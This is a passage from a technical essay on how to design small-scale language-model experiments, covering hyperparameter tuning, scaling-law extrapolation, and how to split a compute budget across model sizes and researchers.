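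Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, got a different result with similar models. They tuned each optimiser at 190 million parameters, then used rules to adjust the settings for larger models. One rule changes each layer's learning rate according to the layer's shape, and another reduces weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) in proportion to the network's width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the settings unchanged as models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even when they used a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

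So poor scaling of hyperparameters could have caused the decline that Wen and colleagues found, but this doesn't prove that it did. They report checking their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so Muon may have had worse settings. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay in their larger models for all four optimisers, and none of these changes improved the results. But they used much smaller batches and didn't cover the long training runs in which Wen and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1. Moonshot chose a version of Muon for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2, which suggests that the optimiser remains useful at scale, but there is no matching AdamW run to compare it with.

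The disagreement is hard to settle because a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. Qiu and colleagues note that loss may fall only as the 0.05 power of compute, so a 2% difference in loss would correspond to a difference of about 40% in compute. At that rate, a 1.2-fold gain in compute efficiency changes the loss by less than 1%, and slightly wrong settings can hide a change that small.

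Stopping large runs early can also mislead researchers comparing optimisers. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so the optimiser with the lowest loss halfway through often didn't have the lowest at the end. In DataDecide, however, partly trained models ranked data recipes well, so the best way to save compute depends on what the researcher is testing.

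### Reinforcement learning methods that start slowly and finish ahead

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the results of reinforcement learning methods change with more compute. In most of the experiments, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved problems it hadn't trained on.

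A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (h/c)^k),

where R₀ is the pass rate before training, A is the ceiling, h is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Rankings can reverse when one method has a higher ceiling but a later midpoint. As an illustration, let R₀ be 0.2 and k be 1. Method X has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, and method Y has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 5,000. X leads until 7,000 GPU-hours. At 100,000, Y is ahead by 0.58 to 0.49.

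Khatri and colleagues found several such cases. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher pass rate later. Larger batches also started slowly but finished ahead. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

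For stable methods, the first part of a run predicted the rest well. The team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and results over the next 50,000 followed the curve closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the team predicted results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

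These predictions extend only two or three times as far as the data, and only for the same model. They also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve fits poorly, so a researcher could learn little about the ceiling from a very small run. Some methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve would not predict. In the team's final recipe, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model but clearly helped the larger one, so a group that kept only what helped the smaller model would have dropped it.

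### The ideas that nobody published

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the compute used to develop each one by adding up the runs in the paper that introduced it. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a seventh of one SmolLM3 ablation. RoPE took 10²⁰ FLOP, and grouped-query attention, a relative of multi-query attention, took about 2 × 10²¹. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took the most compute, at almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice that of SmolLM3's final run.

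About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Nine needed almost none, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, which can be checked without a full training run. Among the others, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. This may mean good ideas are getting harder to demonstrate in small runs, but researchers also had more hardware each year and may simply have used it.

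Barnett warns that these totals leave out failed experiments, early exploration and later tests at larger scale. For judging small runs, a bigger problem is that the list includes only ideas that succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers try 1,000 ideas in small runs. A hundred look good, and 20 of those also help at large scale. Of the 900 that look bad, 10 would have helped at large scale too, but nobody tests them there. The published record then shows 20 successes, all found in small runs. It leaves out the third of the good ideas that small runs missed, and the 80% of promising ideas that didn't help at large scale.

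This weakens both sides of the argument about the transformer. Its origin in small runs shows that such runs can find a major advance, but doesn't show how many they miss. A list of famous advances will also contain many whose gains grew with compute, because people forget the ones whose gains faded.

The optimiser study is a partial remedy, since it retested published claims whether or not developers had adopted them. Most of the claimed speed-ups shrank. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a more general remedy in *ArchSpace*. They say companies rarely report which architectures they abandoned and why, so they have set up a public platform where researchers record failed trials as well as successes. Each proposal is tested at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, then in a longer run with a billion parameters. With one run at each budget, the largest uses about 70% of the first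 stage's compute, so the smaller runs needed to see the trend add relatively little.

A company could also test its small runs on changes whose full-size effects it already knows. Wesanekar and colleagues, who made such a comparison at Meta, suggest rejecting a way of shrinking runs if it gets the direction of more than 15% to 20% of these effects wrong. For unfamiliar architectures, they recommend following small runs with some full-size tests. Those tests would need to include ideas that did badly in small runs, which is expensive because, with the invented numbers above, a group would have to try about 90 rejected ideas at large scale to find one that worked.

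## Is there a smallest experiment worth running?

A group can't keep dividing its budget into smaller runs, because below some size a run predicts the large-scale winner no better than chance. The evidence suggests that no single minimum size exists, though many researchers put it at about 100 million parameters. With enough tuning, models of four million parameters can help settle some questions, while 600 million parameters are too few for others.

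Lourie and colleagues trace the 100-million figure to Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws. Li and colleagues trained models with 12 million to a billion parameters and used them to predict the best ratio of training tokens to parameters at larger scales. When they left out every model above about 100 million parameters, the predicted ratio changed greatly. So small models alone were a poor guide to that ratio, but Li and colleagues did not test whether small models can rank two architectures.

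The predictions also depended heavily on the learning rate. The best rate for the 12-million-parameter models was four times the best rate for the billion-parameter ones, so using one rate for every size will train some of them poorly. Poor tuning could explain part of what looks like a minimum size.

### A scaling law from tiny models

Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size, and checked its prediction for models with 268 million parameters, which take 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. They trained more than 800 models at each of the four small sizes, with randomly chosen values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

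They then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer settings. The last column of the table gives the total compute for the four small sizes, as a multiple of one run at 268 million parameters.

| Settings tried at each size | Result | Compute, in runs at 268 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law | 0.08 |
| 16 | No reliable law yet | 0.3 |
| 64 | A visible law, but imprecise predictions | 1.3 |
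| 256 | An accurate law | 5.3 |

With the full set of runs, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character. Other choices mattered less than tuning. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the prediction's squared error by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without that step.

The accurate law took as much compute as five runs of the model it predicted. A group that only wants to know about models of that size would do better to train them directly. Small runs save compute only when the target model is much larger. For example, the same set of small runs takes a third of the compute needed to train one model with a billion parameters.

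### Why small models need more tuning

At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings were within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one that good in the smaller model and a 73% chance in the larger one. In a comparison of two architectures, both need good settings. If the same percentages hold for each, four tries apiece will find good settings for both only 8% of the time at 4 million parameters and 54% of the time at 134 million.

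To be 95% sure of finding one good setting, the researcher needs 37 tries at 4 million parameters and 10 at 134 million. Even these counts rely on a loose standard for "good", since 0.1 bits is more than 20 times the typical error of the accurate law.

Lourie and colleagues describe the change in terms of the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near the best point. This number falls to one as models grow, so a search has fewer directions to tune at once. Training longer also helps, but mostly in larger models. Increasing only the parameters or only the data barely reduces the sensitivity if the other stays small.

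Part of the difference may come from how the team searched. It used the same range of batch sizes for every model, although small models trained on far less text. The largest batch held 4.2 million tokens, and one in seven of the random settings used it. At that batch size, a 4-million-parameter model, which trained on only 134 million tokens, got just 32 updates, while a 134-million-parameter model got 1,024.

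A researcher who avoided such large batches would probably need fewer tries. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained with small batches are much less sensitive to badly chosen settings. With a batch size of one, the loss was nearly optimal at every learning rate tested, while with large batches it rose sharply as the learning rate moved away from its best value. The 256 settings were what one broad random search needed, and a better search could need fewer.

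Larger models aren't always less sensitive to their settings. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on a small collection of Arabic text repeated up to 100 times. Of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried, 20 came within 10% of the best loss at 150 million parameters, all 25 did at 600 million, and only 15 did at 1.43 billion. Larger models overfit repeated text more easily, which makes bad settings more harmful. But when the team mixed English text into the training data, settings chosen at 150 million parameters still carried over, coming within 0.6% of the best Arabic loss at every larger size.

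### What a tuned experiment costs

If a researcher tries m settings for each idea and each run uses s units of compute, one experiment uses m × s units, and a compute budget B is enough to test B/(m × s) ideas. The minimum informative size therefore applies to the whole tuned experiment, which may be much larger than any single run in it.

An experiment with 256 settings at 4 million parameters takes about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same as one run at 67 million parameters, a quarter of a run at 134 million, or 1/256 of a run at a billion. Tuning uses up much of the compute saved by using small models, but the remaining saving is still large. The 37 tries needed for a 95% chance of a good setting at 4 million parameters take less than 1/270 of the compute of the 10 tries needed at 134 million.

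These ratios count arithmetic operations, and the savings in GPU time are smaller. A 4-million-parameter run needs so few operations that an H100 working at the usual efficiency would finish it in about eight seconds. But a tiny model can't use a large chip fully, and every run also needs time to start up and to evaluate the model. Lourie and colleagues say only that such runs take less than an hour on one GPU. If each took ten minutes, the 256 runs would take 43 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of the roughly 150 that a billion-parameter run would need. Running several tiny models on one chip at the same time would recover some of the lost savings.

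### Where should the normalisation layers go?

To show what tuned small runs can do, Lourie and colleagues returned to the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which took the field almost three years to settle. A transformer's layers are made of sublayers, and the network adds each sublayer's input back to its output. The original 2017 design normalised after this addition (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved the normalisation to before the sublayer (pre-norm). A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most cases but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. The argument ended in 2020, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives a network better-behaved gradients at the start of training.

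Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They used the two smaller sizes to fit a scaling law and the largest to check it. For pre-norm they tried 128 settings at each size. For post-norm, which is harder to tune, they tried 511, 512 and 128. The 256 runs used for the check took 86% of the compute. The other 1,279 runs took less than two-thirds of the compute of a single run at one billion parameters.

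Before comparing the designs, the team ran four diagnostics, each of which tests an assumption that the comparison relies on.

The first checks whether the search came close to the best settings. Near those settings, the loss usually follows a bowl-shaped curve, plus some random noise. If a random search has reached this region, its best scores follow a predictable distribution. Both designs passed, but at 134 million parameters the distribution fit the best half of the pre-norm runs and only the best tenth of the post-norm runs.

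Next, the team checked whether tuning becomes easier as the models grow. If it doesn't, a design that does best in small models could be hard to use in large ones. As the models grew, pre-norm runs increasingly clustered near the best loss, while post-norm runs improved only slightly and many still ended up in a second cluster at a worse loss.

The third diagnostic checks whether prediction error, or loss, is a suitable measure of success. Lourie and colleagues compared loss with accuracy on several tests that small models can partly do, such as ARC Easy. Models with the same loss had similar accuracy whatever their design, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the corresponding abilities with less.

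Finally, they checked whether the laws fitted at 4 and 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 134 million. The pre-norm law predicted it very well. The post-norm law's prediction was reasonable, but would probably have improved with more tuning.

Pre-norm reached lower loss for the same compute over the range the researchers tested, and it was easier to tune at every step. Both results favour the design the field eventually chose. But as with the transformer's advantage over older networks, the researchers already knew the answer. They also had to use judgment, because one version of their extrapolation favoured the other design.

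### Why the curves can't be trusted far from the data

A scaling law for loss has a floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Lourie and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether pre-norm and post-norm had the same floor. When they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested range and post-norm eventually pulled ahead. When they assumed a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead and its lead grew.

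Small models are far above the floor, so their losses reveal little about where it is. As an illustration, let x be compute as a multiple of a 4-million-parameter run, and take two laws:

law 1: loss = 1.0 + 1.0 × x^(−0.10)

law 2: loss = 0.8 + 1.2 × x^(−0.08)

From 4 to 34 million parameters, where x goes from 1 to 64, the losses predicted by the two laws never differ by more than 0.004. That is about as large as the error in the best law that Lourie and colleagues fitted, so we could hardly tell the laws apart from small runs. The predictions differ by 0.04 at a billion parameters and by 0.12 at 10²⁶ FLOP, where law 2 predicts a loss below law 1's floor.

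The team saw this when it fitted the same law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, with very different floors. The successful prediction at 268 million parameters covered a 64-fold increase in compute, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about seven million times more compute than the run at that size. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss, and give more weight to how designs compare within or close to the tested range.

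### What sets the minimum

The size of the smallest useful experiment depends on what question the researcher wants to answer, how much tuning they do, how they score the models, how much larger the target run is, and whether small models have the relevant ability at all.

More tuning can make smaller experiments worth running, but the amount needed varies between stages of training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation, a later stage in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The whole stage improved the model by only 176 points, and the worst settings made it worse than it was before the stage. So a model 1,000 times larger than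 the smallest ones that Lourie and colleagues trained can still need careful tuning.

Predicting the performance of a slightly larger model takes smaller runs than predicting that of a much larger one. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) fine-tuned models with between 10,000 and about 100 million parameters on nine language tasks. For some tasks, the results predicted the performance of a model ten times larger. In a test of choosing between models, the predictions were reliable when the scaling law explained more than 95% of the variation in the small models' results. A group could use a similar threshold to decide when its runs are too small.

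It matters what question a small experiment has to answer, because ranking options is easier than predicting their exact loss. DataDecide ranked most pairs of data recipes correctly using tiny models that were not tuned for each recipe. A poor setting that harms every option about equally doesn't change their order. Heavy tuning is more important when the options need different settings, as pre-norm and post-norm do.

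Lourie and colleagues hold the training data fixed because two models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. Jeha and colleagues found that adding English text lowered the loss on Arabic as much as having 2 to 3 times the original Arabic text would have, but raised accuracy on Arabic questions as much as having 2 to 13 times as much. A researcher who looked only at loss would have underrated the change, however carefully they tuned the models. Small runs can still help to choose data, as DataDecide showed, but they need a measure other than loss.

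Some measures fail in small models because they can't separate one model from another. Mahadik and colleagues asked two AI judges to score models trained with nine combinations of settings. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 600 million, the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the responses were too similar in quality to tell apart. The smallest useful model for choosing these settings by answer quality therefore seems to be between those sizes, although nine combinations are a small sample. Models above that minimum can still mislead, since the rankings sometimes changed sharply from one model size to the next.

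Heineman and colleagues note that on some benchmarks, accuracy stays at chance until models use a great deal of compute. On these benchmarks, a finer measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, can make smaller experiments informative.

If the finer measure shows no progress either, the small model may lack the ability. In pilot tests by Jeha and colleagues, scores on the MMLU exam questions stayed at chance from 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters, whatever the settings, so the team switched to an easier test. That let them continue at the same sizes, but it changed what they were measuring. König and colleagues warn about abilities that appear only in larger models. Tuning smaller models will not help with these.

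## How should a budget be spread over several sizes?

A group that wants to predict the loss of a large model usually does best to train models of several sizes. Tiny models take little compute, so the group can run enough of them to find good settings for that size. But they are much smaller than the target, so the group also needs a few larger runs to estimate the trend. Lourie and colleagues derive how many runs each size should get, based on how much an error at that size changes the prediction, how quickly more tuning shrinks that error, and how much compute a run takes.

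### How an error at one size reaches the prediction

If loss follows a power law with no floor, it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. A researcher can measure the best loss at several sizes, fit a line by least squares and extend it to the target. The predicted log loss is then a weighted sum of the measured ones. The weight on size j is its leverage:

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S,

where K is the number of sizes, u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms, u* is the logarithm of the target size, and S is the sum of the squared distances (u_j − ū)². If the measured log loss at size j is too high by ε, the prediction moves by h_j × ε.

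Lourie and colleagues take four equally spaced sizes, which we can number 1 to 4, and a target one step beyond the largest, at 5. Then ū is 2.5, S is 5, and the largest size has a leverage of 1/4 + (2.5 × 1.5)/5 = 1. The four leverages are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. A 1% error at the largest size moves the prediction by 1%, while the same error at the second size has no effect. The smallest size has negative leverage because raising the left end of the line lowers the right end.

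In the example, each size takes four times as much compute as the last, which fits models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and a target of 67 million. For a target of a billion parameters, the leverages grow to −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. So the second size has no influence on the prediction only when the target is one step above the largest size.

Leverage also grows when the sizes are close together. Predicting the loss at 134 million parameters from models of 17 and 34 million gives leverages of −2 and 3. Using models of 4 and 34 million instead gives −0.67 and 1.67. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend a few widely spaced sizes over many neighbouring ones.

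### How quickly tuning shrinks the error

The measured loss at each size is the lowest found by a random search over hyperparameters, so it is normally a little above the best possible loss. Lourie (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found the same bowl shape near the best settings in image classification and fine-tuning as in language-model pretraining, with the excess loss growing as the square of the distance from those settings.

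Let γ be the effective number of hyperparameters, or the number of directions in which the bowl slopes. The share of random settings within a distance r of the bottom is proportional to r^γ. After M tries, the closest setting is therefore at a distance of roughly M^(−1/γ), and squaring this gives the expected excess loss:

ε = A × M^(−2/γ),

where A depends on how widely losses vary within the bowl. If γ is 2, doubling the number of runs halves the error. If γ is 1, it cuts the error to a quarter. Lourie and colleagues calculate that the accuracy 100 runs give when γ is 2 takes about 14 runs when γ is 1 and 858 when γ is 3.

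M counts only the runs that fall in the bowl. At the end of training, Lourie and colleagues fitted the bowl to the best 8% of runs at 4 million parameters and to the best 50% at 134 million. A group that needs 100 runs in the bowl would have to launch about 1,250 runs at the smaller size and 200 at the larger one.

### The best number of runs at each size

The plan minimises the total of |h_j| × A_j × M_j^(−2/γ_j) over all sizes. The total compute, the sum of M_j × s_j, has to equal the budget B. Under the best plan, one more unit of compute reduces the error by the same amount at every size, because otherwise the group could gain by moving compute from one size to another. Call this common amount κ. Then

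M_j = (2|h_j|A_j / (γ_j κ s_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2)),

and the group chooses κ so that the plan uses exactly B.

The exponent is 1/2 when γ is 2 and 1/3 when γ is 1. Runs that use more compute therefore get fewer repeats, but the number of repeats falls more slowly than the compute per run rises, so larger sizes still get more of the total compute.

Lourie and colleagues assume that γ is 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger ones. A run at each size uses q times as much compute as a run at the next size down, and here q is 4. The largest size has twice the leverage of the second largest, so it gets (2/q)^(1/3), or about 0.8, times as many runs. Since each run uses four times as much compute, the largest size gets about 3.2 times as much compute in total as the second largest.

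Suppose that A is the same at every size, the smallest run uses 1 unit, and the budget is 768 units, enough for 12 of the largest runs. The table compares the best plan with two simpler ones. The error is in multiples of A.

| Plan | Runs at 1 unit | Runs at 4 units | Runs at 16 units | Runs at 64 units | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 91 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.026 |
| Equal number of runs | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.074 |
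| Equal compute | 192 | 48 | 12 | 3 | 0.117 |

In the best plan, the smallest size gets more than four-fifths of the runs but only 12% of the compute, while the largest gets two-thirds of the compute. If the target is a billion parameters instead, the best plan is 93, 23, 8 and 7 runs, from the smallest size to the largest. The second-smallest size now matters, but the large runs still use most of the compute.

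The result depends on q, the ratio of compute per run between successive sizes. In their derivation, Lourie and colleagues assume that a run's compute is proportional to its number of parameters, but elsewhere in the paper they assume it is proportional to the square of that number. For models that double in size at each step, q would be 2 under the first rule, and the two largest sizes would get equal numbers of runs. A group can avoid choosing between the rules by using measured GPU time, which would also account for how poorly tiny models use a large chip.

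### What the formula leaves out

Lourie and colleagues have not yet run this plan, and its formula adds up errors as if they never cancelled. Incomplete tuning always makes the measured loss too high, but the leverages have different signs, so the errors partly cancel. If the loss at every size is 1% too high, the prediction is also 1% too high, because the leverages sum to 1. For the billion-parameter target, the formula would give an error of 5.2%. The formula therefore gives a worst case, and tuning every size about equally well may help more than it implies.

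Estimating the floor is a more serious problem, because small models give little information about it. Loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the researcher subtracts the floor, and subtracting the wrong amount bends the line. More tuning at the same four sizes would do little to fix this, but runs closer to the target size would help more.

The plan is also bad at detecting a bend. It gives the second size a single run because an error there has no effect on a straight-line fit. But a well-measured point in the middle would show that the line isn't straight. A group that doubts the straight line should tune its middle sizes properly, even though the formula gives them almost none of the budget.

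Random seeds add error too, beyond the error from tuning. Lourie and colleagues kept the seeds fixed, so their runs differed mainly in their hyperparameters. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. They report that random starting values alone can change loss by up to 4%. Larger models generally gave better predictions, but several small models sometimes predicted better than one large model because using several averaged out this variation.

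If sampling noise were the only error, the best plan would minimise the sum of each squared leverage divided by the number of runs, the classical approach in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (2014). For a similar problem with costs, *Optimal allocation of sample size for randomization-based inference from 2ᴷ factorial designs* (2023) shows that spending on each group should be proportional to its spread times the square root of its unit cost. Together, these imply that the number of runs should be proportional to |h_j| × η/√s_j. With the same noise η at every size, the 768-unit budget would allow about 36, 1, 9 and 9 runs. Most runs are still small and most compute still goes to the largest size, so that advice holds whether tuning or noise causes most of the error.

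When both are present, picking the best run adds a bias. Luck contributes more to the best of 91 noisy runs than to the best of 8, so the smallest models look better than they are. Their leverage is negative, so the prediction for the large model is then too high. Retraining the winning settings with new seeds would remove this bias at the smallest size for very little compute.

### Choosing runs one at a time

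A plan fixed in advance can't take into account the results of the first few runs. If those results leave two scaling laws equally plausible, the next run should be one for which the two laws predict different losses.

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called SL². After each run, the method fits the chosen type of law from 64 starting points and groups the results into a few plausible versions. It then estimates how much each possible next run would reduce uncertainty about the large target models, counting both the uncertainty within each version and the disagreement between versions. It divides this expected reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, which penalises expensive runs only mildly.

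The team tested SL² on eight tasks with 65 candidate laws, using results from runs others had already completed. The table shows R² on the large held-out models. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average result for those models, and a negative value is worse. V-optimal design is a classical method that also chooses runs to improve predictions at the target, but it uses only the best-fitting version of the law.

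| What the law describes | Budget used | Cheapest runs first | V-optimal design | SL² | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | 10% | −0.80 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mixture of training data | 50% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary size | 10% | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Parallel processing of one input | 10% | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mixture of experts | 10% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
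| Limited training data | 10% | −0.40 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Sparsity | 50% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Model size and data | 10% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

SL² averaged 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a fit to every run. Extra data can make a prediction worse when the law has slightly the wrong shape, because the many small runs pull the curve away from the few large ones. But dropping the small runs did worse than keeping them all. A fit to only the more expensive half of the runs averaged 0.61, and a fit to only the cheaper half averaged 0.32.

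V-optimal design averages 0.77, so most of the benefit comes from choosing runs that are informative about the target. Considering several versions of the law adds a little more, mainly when the budget is small.

SL² predicted poorly for learning rate and batch size even with 10% of the budget, and its predictions for sparsity were mediocre with half of it. With only 1% of the budget, every method failed completely on parallel processing. Li and colleagues left out two tasks, one with very little data and one whose U-shaped results the available laws fitted badly. They warn that SL² may be unreliable when performance changes abruptly at a size beyond the small runs. SL² also picks one run at a time, which is slow for a group that could train dozens of models at once.

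*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) instead saves compute by stopping unpromising runs early. The basic method trains every model briefly, continues only those with the lowest loss, and repeats. In a second version, a statistical model (the surrogate) predicts where each loss curve is heading, so that large models that start slowly aren't dropped too soon.

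They tested both versions on 90 training curves from language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, drawing 5, 10 or 20 models at a time. Both gave scaling laws close to the one from full training, with 76% to 98.7% less compute. When stopping by current loss had missed the best available model, the surrogate found one with a loss 2% to 3% lower on average. But it barely improved the scaling law, and made it slightly worse in several settings. The surrogate is designed to find the single lowest loss, while fitting a scaling law requires good results at every level of compute.

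Other methods combine the choice of runs with tuning. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) begin with the runs that need the least compute and allow larger ones step by step. They use a statistical model to estimate the losses of settings they haven't tried. Using 1% of the compute of a full grid of runs, they fitted a scaling law whose predictions at 10²⁵ FLOP differed by about 1% from those of a law fitted to the whole grid. This shows that the method can reproduce the full grid's predictions, but not that those predictions are right at that size. They have yet to test it on a new set of large runs.

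Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*, trained new models with 9.4 million to 600 million parameters to learn how the best learning rate changes with size. They always chose the run expected to remove the most uncertainty about that relationship per unit of compute. This took less than a tenth of the compute of a grid search. An earlier grid search for a similar scaling law had used 3,700 models and nearly a million GPU-hours.

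AI agents make much worse predictions when they have to choose the runs themselves. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent systems 30 prediction problems on which a standard power law does poorly. When the agents could see all the small-run results, each system's median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose which results to see, and were charged the compute each original run had used, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The agents tended to choose runs that used little compute, but using more did not guarantee better predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest median while typically using 4% of the compute needed for all the runs.

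Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing which runs to fit with the standard power law. Many of their problems involve several groups of models, such as different architectures. With 2% of the full compute budget, choosing the runs that used the least compute in every group gave a median R² of −1.46. Spreading the choices from the least to the most compute-intensive run in each group raised it to about zero. That is still poor, but the improvement is consistent with the theory of leverage, since runs bunched at one end of the range provide little information about the slope.

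### Predicting one recipe or ranking many ideas

A group that ranks ideas needs only the differences between their losses. A wrong floor or a tuning shortfall that every idea shares therefore does no harm, though it would throw off a prediction of one recipe's loss. But each idea needs its own runs, and using the 768-unit plan for 100 ideas would take as much compute as 1,200 of the largest runs.

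An option that uses less compute is to train each idea once at each of the four sizes and extend the line. This takes 85 units per idea, compared with 64 for one run at the largest size. But the prediction for the billion-parameter target has √(1.7² + 0.4² + 0.9² + 2.2²), or about 2.9, times the noise of a single run. A single run at 34 million parameters avoids this added noise, but it can't show any change in the idea's advantage between that size and a billion.

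If the line is straight, the four-size plan ranks ideas better only when the ideas typically change the trend by more than about 2.8 times the noise. Most tweaks to a recipe probably don't change it that much, which would help explain why none of the scaling-law methods in DataDecide beat a ranking at a single size.

The group could also borrow the trend from another recipe. Choshen and colleagues found that one model from a new family, combined with a slope from another family, was sometimes enough to predict a larger model's loss. They used this method to predict the loss of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from one-billion-parameter runs. For Meta's OPT models, however, a prediction for 175 billion parameters was 15% off even when it started from 30 billion parameters.

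Borrowing a trend is also less useful for ranking ideas than for prediction. The borrowed trend adds nothing to a comparison at one size if every idea has the same floor and exponent, and it hides the differences between ideas if their trends differ.

An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro made this mistake in one of Meng and colleagues' problems, which covered 22 combinations of image-model architecture and training objective. It collected eight results for each of four combinations that needed little compute, but only two early results for each of 14 others, then assumed that all had the same exponent. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and the 14 combinations accounted for 96% of the error. A few larger runs among those 14 could have tested the assumption.

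The best mix of run sizes depends on the goal. To predict how well one important recipe will perform, a group should tune with many tiny runs and put most of its compute into the largest size its budget allows. To rank many ideas, it should test most of them at one size and use several sizes only for the current recipe and for ideas likely to change the trend across sizes, such as a new architecture.

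In the invented units above, a budget of 10,000 would cover the full plan for the current recipe, one 64-unit run for each of 100 ideas, and 11 runs at the next size up. Most of those 11 should go to the leading ideas. Using three or four of them on ideas picked at random would roughly check whether the ranking changes with size.

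## How many automated researchers can a fixed budget keep useful?

A budget B can usefully support about B/s* runs, where s* is the efficient run size, however many researchers are available to start them. In the retailer example, the budget is 1,000 units and s* is about 37.5, so the budget supports 26 or 27 runs. If each researcher brings one idea, a 28th researcher can't add anything by testing theirs, although they may help in other ways.

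### One shared pool or equal slices

Adding researchers beyond that point can be harmless or very wasteful, depending on how the group divides its compute. With a shared pool, the group gives each idea it tests a run of the efficient size and leaves the other ideas untested. With equal slices, each of the N researchers gets B/N units to test their own ideas. The table uses the retailer's numbers, where the average idea loses five points.

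| Researchers | Slice for each | Total value, shared pool | Total value, equal slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 26 | 38 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.21 |

If 200 researchers split the budget equally, together they achieve about half as much as one researcher who spends the whole budget on a single test, which is worth 0.40. Assigning 26 full-size runs by lottery instead would bring the total back to 3.5.

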